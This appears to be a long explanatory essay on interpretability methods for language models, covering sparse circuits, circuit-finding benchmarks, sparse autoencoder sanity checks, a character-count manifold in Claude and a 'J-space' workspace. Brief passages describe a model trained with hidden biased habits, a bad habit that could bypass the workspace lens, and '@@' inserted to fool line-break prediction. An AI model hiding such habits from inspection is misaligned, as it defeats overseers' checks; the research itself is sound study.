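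Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens would average 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 would average 0.2, so the model would close both correctly. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens would average only 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket.

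Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the complete model. They also made the model add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting a comment with unmatched opening brackets before it. Long lists also caused the mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that these models may use a similar procedure.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models with the same ability. For a given total size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Increasing the total size can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

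Gao and colleagues also explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day's work on each. Knowing the task helped a lot. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without data from the task. The quotation circuit is more promising, because its four main components have only 41 connections in total and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

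To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

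### Which tests the accounts pass

The bracket circuit passes the first test for one narrow task, because it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. An attribution graph can't pass this test in the same way, because researchers make it after the model has processed the prompt. The weights for addition come closer to passing, since they describe how features interact across all 10,000 sums.

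Attribution graphs do best at predicting the effects of interventions, though they predict what an intervention will affect more reliably than the size of the effect. Across many pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected substitute pointed in much the same direction as those in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew in later layers, and the predicted sizes of the changes became especially unreliable.

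There is some evidence of successful repair. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have odd habits, including recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered chocolate. Suppressing features linked to its trained biases changed the answer to vegetables. But most of the influence towards chocolate in the graph came through other routes, so the repair worked without removing the main cause. Neither method has passed the stricter version of the test, which requires building a part from the description, because the transcoder learned to copy the model and Gao and colleagues' circuits were left after pruning a trained network.

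The fourth test is whether the account gives a procedure that someone else could carry out. The quotation circuit passes easily, since a programmer could write its two steps in a few lines of code. The account of addition gives the main steps but omits many of the features involved. For Dallas, the researchers can describe a real but very short procedure, in which the model goes from the city to the state and then to the state's capital. It is harder to know whether a different procedure would fit the same evidence, because there is no ground truth to check against.

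## Checking the methods where the answer is known

A researcher who has traced a circuit in a language model can't look up the right answer, but can test the same method on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording proposed this for neuroscience after their experiment on the 6502 chip, and AI researchers have since built networks for the purpose. Some of these tests are positive controls, in which a good method should find something known to be there. Others are negative controls, in which there is nothing to find, so a method that reports success is unreliable.

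### Testing the tools of neuroscience on trained networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) argues that artificial networks are better suited to such tests than a chip. Artificial neurons work roughly like real ones, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. The test can be fair even if the network doesn't work like a brain. Two species may solve the same task in different ways, and a good method should still reveal something about each.

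Testing an analysis on an artificial network also rules out missing data as the reason it fails, because researchers can record everything in the network. In brain studies, neuroscientists often blame what they can't explain on neuromodulators or regions they didn't record. If an analysis can't explain an artificial network, either the analysis is at fault or there is no simple explanation, which Lindsay accepts is possible.

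Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay prefers to test methods on systems whose workings nobody knows in advance. Researchers who already know the answer may use that knowledge to reach it, then credit the method. This was a risk with the 6502, because the researchers already had a list of its signals. Simple test systems also favour methods designed to find simple answers. Lindsay would instead have researchers use a method to form a hypothesis, predict the effect of an intervention from it, and then intervene to check the prediction.

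Several studies of artificial networks have cast doubt on the common method of looking for sharply tuned neurons. They found that these neurons matter much less to performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong tuning sometimes goes with worse performance.

### Networks with a known program

Experiments can show that an account of a network is wrong, but researchers can check a method's whole answer only on a network that someone has designed. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each token separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP layer. The other gathers values from several tokens, and Tracr turns it into an attention head.

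One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Given "xacx", an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network's residual stream has only 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

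Each variable in this network has its own direction at right angles to the others, so nothing is in superposition and a complete catalogue would be very short. Real language models are much less neat, and Lindner and colleagues say that their compiled models are "not necessarily realistic". To make them more realistic, they trained a matrix to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, much as Elhage and colleagues had seen in their toy networks.

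In 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of networks that fall between compiled and ordinary ones. For each network, they chose a circuit, then trained the network until its parts played the roles in that circuit. The weights therefore come from training, as in an ordinary model, but the circuits are designed by hand and the tasks are fairly simple.

### MIB's test of circuit-finding methods

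Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods. For one part of it, they followed InterpBench and trained a model with a known circuit. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary.

Each method scored every connection in the model for importance. To grade the methods, Mueller and colleagues calculated how likely a connection from the true circuit was to score higher than one from outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and guessing should give about 0.5. The best method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, got 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

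The most direct method did worst, at 0.28. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time and measures how much the output changes, so it needs no approximation. On GPT-2, where the true circuit is unknown, the same method scored best on how well its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly elsewhere because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections separately can mislead when several work together. The 0.28 score comes from only one artificial model, but without it the method's results on GPT-2 would have seemed a strong reason to use it.

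### SAE features against neurons

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. If the method has correctly located the model's record of the carry, replacing that record with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

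Mueller and colleagues swapped either the whole activation vector at one place, some of its individual numbers (which they call neurons), or some features from published SAEs. An algorithm chose the neurons and features that made the swaps work best on training examples. They also used a supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for each quantity. The table gives some scores for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

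| Quantity | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, school science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent a city is in | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Country a city is in | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS usually did best, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions to make the swaps succeed. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since the same algorithm selected both. SAE features were rarely better than neurons and often worse, although SAEs are meant to provide better units. DAS beat neurons on most of the quantities, so there seem to be useful directions that don't line up with neurons, but the SAEs didn't provide them.

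These results are weaker evidence than the test with the known circuit, because nobody knows whether the models use the quantities Mueller and colleagues looked for. The researchers say the models may have no carry at all. That would fit what Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds by combining an estimate of the total with a separately calculated last digit. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the quantity.

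### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Circuit-finding methods usually choose the most faithful candidate circuit. To measure faithfulness, researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, for example with activations from a different prompt, and compare the output with the intact model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is also the better one. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which other researchers had published circuits in ordinary trained models.

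Geng and colleagues call one circuit better than another if it more often gives the same answer as the intact model on new prompts. They ran four discovery methods many times and compared pairs of circuits that each method produced. In the ordinary models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In the InterpBench models, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%.

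Most of these mistakes were small. In the ordinary models, the circuit with the higher score agreed with the intact model about one or two percentage points less often. Setting the outside signals to zero made mistakes more common and sometimes much larger. In one InterpBench model, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. The altered version got the higher score 72% of the time, and in those cases it agreed with the intact model 61 percentage points less often on average.

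Their explanation is that replacing the outside signals gives the remaining parts unfamiliar inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. They restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, on new prompts as well as the original ones. The result shows that the replacements can cause the error, but not that restoring signals usually works, because they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair.

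A circuit can also match a model's answers without being the circuit the model uses. For one InterpBench task, a discovery method produced 30 different circuits that matched the intact model's answers every time, while the known circuit matched them only 97.8% of the time. For this comparison, Geng and colleagues expanded the known circuit from 14 connections to 177 by keeping every connection leading out of its parts. Many of the 177 may do very little, so the 30 circuits could share the important connections and differ in the others, but matching the model's answers can't show whether they do.

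The published circuits in ordinary models are even less certain, because they are themselves findings from earlier research. One circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, agreed with the intact model only 34% of the time.

### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a negative control on the scores that researchers use to judge feature labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that either had not been trained or had their weights replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they replaced each token's input to a trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

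For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each label to judge whether marked words in a passage activated the feature. If the scores on this task reflected what a network had learned, they should have been much lower for the untrained versions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with noisy inputs scored close to chance.

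This is probably because a random network still processes every occurrence of a word similarly. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to label, but they reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the models. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

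H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the activity that falls on each token. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained models, the average rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it tended to stay low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the features from noisy inputs had it too, but only trained models had features with both high entropy and accurate labels.

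Some earlier results point the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did distinguish a trained model from a random one, but their model had only one layer. Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer difference in their smaller models. They argue that a high average label score doesn't prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them. Recurrence across training runs appears to be a better test, judging by Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a random GPT-2.

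### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. They generated 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added about 20 of them together to make each activation vector. They trained four SAE designs with the correct number of entries and the correct number active at once, neither of which researchers know when they work on a real model.

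When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the dictionary, yet these SAEs still accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations. TopK limits the number of active features for each input, while BatchTopK limits it across a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

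In real models, some features are far more common than others, so in a second version of the test the rarest features appeared about once in 300,000 inputs and the most common about once in 16. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four accounted for 71% of the variance.

The missing features were mostly rare. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from them and approximate the rest with directions that match no feature on the list. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete catalogue, especially if they are worried about rare behaviour.

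### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. In the first version, the decoder directions stayed fixed. In the second, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder directions stayed fixed, so training had little control over when each feature fired. The table compares these versions with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

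| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Identifying a topic from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Feature labels predicted firing with an accuracy of 0.88 for the SAE with the nearly fixed decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

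The conclusion is fair, but the claim that the random versions "match" the trained SAE is too strong. No single version matched it on every measure, and across all models and layers the trained SAEs were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on the last two measures in the table.

The nearly fixed decoder is also not completely random, because its directions can still partly learn. A direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. The score for changing facts fell only to 0.68 under this stricter limit, so partial learning may not be the whole explanation.

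The version with the fixed encoder is the hardest test for labels, because a label describes when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. Only about 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Label scores can therefore detect features that fire more or less at random, but not directions that are mostly random.

### Several correct accounts of one network

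In all these tests, researchers compare a method's answer with a single correct one. But a network may have more than one correct description, even when it is very small. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

One account is that h₁ detects whether at least one input is on, h₂ detects whether both are, and the network outputs yes if h₁ is active and h₂ is not. Another is that h₁ counts the inputs that are on, and the network subtracts 2 if both are on. Both accounts predict the correct output for all four possible inputs. When both inputs are on, h₁ is 2, which favours the counting account, but someone who recorded only whether each neuron was active would miss this.

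In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR and listed the possible explanations. They found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR without error, and each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started with an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that could represent its steps, and found 159 mappings that passed the test of swapping values between inputs.

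XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little data to rule out explanations. A richer task would rule out more, but a larger network also contains many more possible circuits, so the problem may not shrink with size.

If several accounts fit equally well, researchers can look for an intervention for which they predict different results. In the small network above, an experimenter could set h₁ to 1 while both inputs are on. The output should fall from 0 to −1 under the counting account and stay at "no" under the other. If the accounts predict the same result for every intervention anyone cares about, any of them will do for prediction or repair. Méloux and colleagues suggest that such an account may be all researchers need.

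Someone who claims to have found *the* procedure a network uses has to show that the alternatives fail, but published accounts of circuits seldom list any. The possibility of several correct descriptions also complicates tests with compiled networks, because a method might be marked wrong for giving a correct description that differs from the original program.

### Whether the results carry over to large models

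The main doubt about all these tests is whether a method that works on a small or artificial system will also work on a large trained model, and whether one that fails on such a system will fail everywhere. Failure on an easy problem seems more informative than success, but only if the problem is easier than a real network in every way that affects the method. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their problem was, because it left out the correlations that real networks have between features.

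The artificial problem may have been harder than the real one in one respect. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Features in the artificial data therefore interfered with each other more than the same number would in the real model. TopK solved the problem when all the features were equally common, so it was solvable in that case, but the other designs' failures may not show how they would perform in a larger space.

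Success in a simple setting is also hard to generalize to a real language model. TopK did best on the planted features, but on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its earlier success came from the simple setting. Their results make this hard to establish, because measures that don't separate good features from random ones can't show that TopK lost its advantage.

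Several comparisons suggest that conclusions from small or artificial models can be too optimistic. Label scores separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. Geng and colleagues found that, across all four discovery methods combined, the worse circuit won 18.0% of comparisons in ordinary models and 8.7% in InterpBench. The tasks and models differed, so realism may not be the only reason for the gap.

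Researchers could learn more by testing a method on a series of increasingly realistic networks, from Tracr's compiled programs to InterpBench and beyond. But even the most realistic of these would be far from a commercial language model. To build a model like that with known workings, researchers would have to specify in advance how it works, which is what the methods are supposed to find out.

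## Explanations that do not start from a list of units

The makers of a large model specify how it will learn, but nobody specifies in advance how it will work. Some researchers therefore think an explanation should start with how the model learns. Others would start with the activity of all the neurons together, the procedure the system follows, or its behaviour. None of these approaches begins with a list of units, but each has to pass the same tests as a catalogue.

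### How the system learned

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, millions of weights hold what the network has learned about many kinds of object. The code is far easier to understand than the weights or the tuning and connections that result from them. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists would gain from studying development and learning.

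The code specifies an architecture, an objective (a quantity L that training should make small) and a learning rule, usually some version of

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L is the slope of L with respect to each of them, and η is the size of the step.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They see complexity as the obstacle, since researchers can already measure everything about training. They want to predict coarse quantities, such as how a model's error changes as the model grows, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule.

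Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve on paper. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and that it has to learn to multiply by a target T, with L = ½(T − uv)². If u and v start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, the product p = uv grows according to

dp/dt = 2p(T − p)

p grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its target, T. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway there after about 1.0 units of time if T is 4, and after about 3.5 if T is 1. A network with many such pairs of weights would therefore learn strong patterns in its data before weak ones, an order nobody could work out from a list of the finished weights.

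The same example shows that this approach leaves out some facts about a particular model. If T is 4, training might end with u = 2 and v = 2, or with u = 4 and v = 1. The learning rule keeps u² − v² constant, so the result depends on the starting weights. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but adding 0.1 to u raises the product to 4.2 in the first and 4.1 in the second. Someone who knew only the code could predict the trained network's behaviour but not the effect of this intervention.

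*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises the further difficulty that the training data are also part of the explanation and are far from compact. It asks whether every account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs.

The code, the data and the starting weights together determine the trained model, but only in the way that the 6502's netlist determines what happens in Donkey Kong. To find out what the model does with a given prompt, someone would have to run the training, which would leave them with a set of weights to study.

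Simon and colleagues accept this limit and say that learning mechanics should not try to describe everything. They expect it to be the physics of deep learning, and the study of mechanisms inside trained models to be the biology. Such a theory might explain why some kinds of models tend to learn a certain habit, but a company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release has that habit still has to examine the model.

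### The activity of whole populations

David Barack and John Krakauer (2021) contrasted two views of how brains produce thought, which they named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington and the physicist John Hopfield. Sherringtonians explain thought by individual neurons and the connections between them, while Hopfieldians explain it by patterns of activity across a whole population. If we record 1,000 neurons, their activity at any moment is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the point moves as the activity changes. A Hopfieldian explains a decision by the shape of that space and the paths through it, and treats the neurons mainly as the material that makes the paths possible. Barack and Krakauer argued that the Hopfieldian view explains cognition better.

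An experiment by Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues (2013) shows what such an explanation looks like. They trained two monkeys to watch a cloud of moving, coloured dots. A cue signalled whether the monkeys should judge the direction of the motion or the colour, and ignore the other. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets.

Mante and colleagues found that irrelevant information reached the prefrontal cortex, although one might expect the brain to block it earlier. When the monkey was judging motion, the colour of the dots still affected the activity of the population they recorded there. Many single neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so their catalogue entries would have been confusing. But across the whole population, the researchers could find separate directions for motion, colour and choice.

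They trained an artificial network on the same task and studied its dynamics to see how a system could let irrelevant information in and still ignore it. For each cue, the network had a line of states at which its activity could rest, and the activity's position along the line recorded the evidence so far. Evidence pushed the activity off the line, and the activity then slid back in a direction that depended on the cue.

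A two-dimensional version with invented numbers shows why that is enough. Let the line be the horizontal axis, with the activity starting at (0, 0). A burst of motion evidence pushes it to (1, 1), and a burst of colour evidence pushes it to (1, −1). If the cue says "motion", the activity returns to the line along diagonals that run from upper left to lower right. From (1, 1) it slides down to (2, 0), so the motion evidence leaves a lasting mark. From (1, −1) it slides up to (0, 0), and the colour evidence disappears. If the cue says "colour", the diagonals run the other way and the results are reversed. In general,

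distance moved along the line = s · b

where b is the push and s depends on the cue. Here s is (1, 1) for motion and (1, −1) for colour.

Someone could carry out this procedure on other hardware, and a list of the neurons' separate responses would not have suggested it. But Mante and colleagues established it in the artificial network. The evidence that the monkeys used it is weaker, because it rests on their neural activity following similar paths. Marino Pagan and colleagues later showed that networks can solve such tasks in several ways, including by changing the input itself, and that the existing recordings were compatible with all of them. When they trained rats on a related task, individual animals seemed to use different combinations of these ways. Different mechanisms can therefore fit the same recordings even when researchers plot the whole population.

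### Counting characters along a curve

The best example from a language model involves predicting where a line of text will end. Old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will end, a model has to track how many characters it contains so far, although the model's input is tokens, not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

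Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters in the line so far, each over its own range. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. They then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A curve like this is a one-dimensional manifold, and the ten features mark positions along it.

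The curve explains the next step better than the signposts do. To tell that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines. An attention head does this by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other, with an offset of a few characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model represents both quantities as angles, with 2 degrees per character. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. If the head rotates every count forward by 16 degrees, these two match, and the cosine of the angle between them reaches its maximum of 1. For the same width, a count of 10 leaves an angle of 64 degrees and a cosine of only 0.44. The same head works for a width of 80, where the match comes at a count of 72. If the model stored each quantity as a length along a single direction, the head could only multiply the two, and the product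 would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

In Haiku, the directions for count and width had a similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head acted on them and close to 1 afterwards. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Near the end of the model, the directions representing that estimate and the length of the next word are almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

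Interventions support the account. Removing the six dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers could also change whether the model started a new line by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count.

It also led them to a new way of fooling the model. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly looked like code. The training data explain why such a weakness might exist, but the researchers found it by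 examining the heads.

The geometry also has limits. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing the main spiral from a model's character count had little effect at the usual line widths but increased errors as the lines got wider. For ordinary lines, the model may have had other ways to do the task, just as either of two units was enough in the earlier network. The spiral also fitted the model's activity fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69), but poorly when the range went up to 300 (R² = 0.18).

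The researchers also knew what to plot, because counts have a natural order. Gurnee and colleagues say the approach becomes difficult with concepts that are hard to put on a scale. They relied entirely on features for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word.

### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for structure on a larger scale. It starts from a theory of the brain in which most processing happens in separate specialised systems, while a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace" that many of them can use. In this theory, people can report and reason with what is in the workspace.

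The researchers looked for something similar in Claude by asking which activity makes the model likely to say a given word, now or later. They measured how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights that turn the final layer into word scores, gives a list of the words that h makes the model more likely to output. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. It assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary, and only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The J-space is their name for the activity that can be built from a few of these directions.

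The result looks rather like a catalogue, but nobody had to find or label the entries, because the entries and their labels both came from the vocabulary. It therefore has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to express, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

Their main evidence comes from swapping one word's direction for another's. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. During the computation, "spider" appears in the lens, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

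Such swaps could work even if the J-space had no special role, since representations of the same concept outside it might be just as effective. To check, the researchers found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space later. This is good evidence that the J-space matters far more to this kind of reasoning than its size suggests.

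It doesn't carry everything, however. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Character counting gave a similar result. When the model only had to continue a text with fixed line widths, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Someone using only the lens would therefore have missed the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found.

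The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a workspace layer's activations. The researchers warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass it, just as line-breaking does. A swap shows that later parts of the model use a concept, but not how they turn "spider" into 8.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark, but note that the brain's workspace should have neurons with their own anatomy, whereas the J-space is spread over ordinary units that also carry other information. Someone who catalogued Claude's neurons one by one would be unlikely to notice the J-space. They also say that the study hasn't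 fully demonstrated the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that their theory predicts, although experiments added after their first draft do show middle layers settling abruptly on one reading of an ambiguous word.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reports in the same commentary that he replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some such space for intermediate results, but not that it has all its supposed properties. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

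### Writing down the procedure

A more demanding aim is to state the procedure a network follows, which is the middle of Marr's three levels. The standard example is a small transformer that Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at 0 after 112, as on a clock face. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. It first memorised these and only much later learned to add the pairs it had not seen.

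The network represents each number a as an angle wa, stored as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. To add a and b, it combines these values according to the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The angle-addition identities give 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and 0.87 for its sine, which are the values for 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A full turn doesn't change an angle's sine or cosine, so no separate step is needed to find the remainder.

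The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies

For the right answer, every term is 1. With only the lowest frequency, the answers on either side of it would score 0.998, so the right answer would barely stand out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one of them usually scores much lower at another.

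Evidence from inside the network supports this account. In a Fourier transform of the weights that represent the numbers, only a few frequencies stood out, and most neurons followed a single frequency. Removing any of the five main frequencies from the output worsened the network's performance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The account clearly passes the procedure test, since a person could carry out the procedure by hand with a protractor.

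It doesn't follow that every network trained to add on a clock uses the same procedure. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks with a slightly different design take the point halfway between the two numbers. The distance of this midpoint from the centre of the clock is the size of

cos(w(a − b)/2)

while the line through the centre on which it lies depends only on a + b. On the ordinary clock, the midpoints for 9 + 5 and 8 + 6 lie in the same direction, at distances of 0.5 and 0.87, so both indicate the answer 2. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and indicates nothing. A network that uses midpoints needs its other frequencies to settle such cases.

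Zhong and colleagues called the two procedures the clock and the pizza. Both give the right sums, but only the pizza network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues could compare the two because the task is tiny and its mathematics is well known. For a task such as deciding whether to refuse a request, nobody has a comparable list of candidate procedures.

### Starting from behaviour

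In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscientists had become so good at recording and silencing neurons that they were neglecting behaviour. They said that finding that an animal needs certain neurons for a task does not explain how it performs the task. They recommended first studying the behaviour carefully enough to divide it into component processes, and then looking for neurons that carry them out.

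In an earlier experiment, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer investigated why people with Parkinson's disease move slowly. One explanation was that they slow down because they can't be accurate at normal speed. The researchers asked patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients were as accurate as healthy people, but needed more attempts to produce enough movements at the required speed. This counts against the accuracy explanation and suggests that the disease makes people less inclined to put effort into a movement. Mazzoni and colleagues reached this conclusion from behaviour alone, and it changes what researchers who record neurons should look for.

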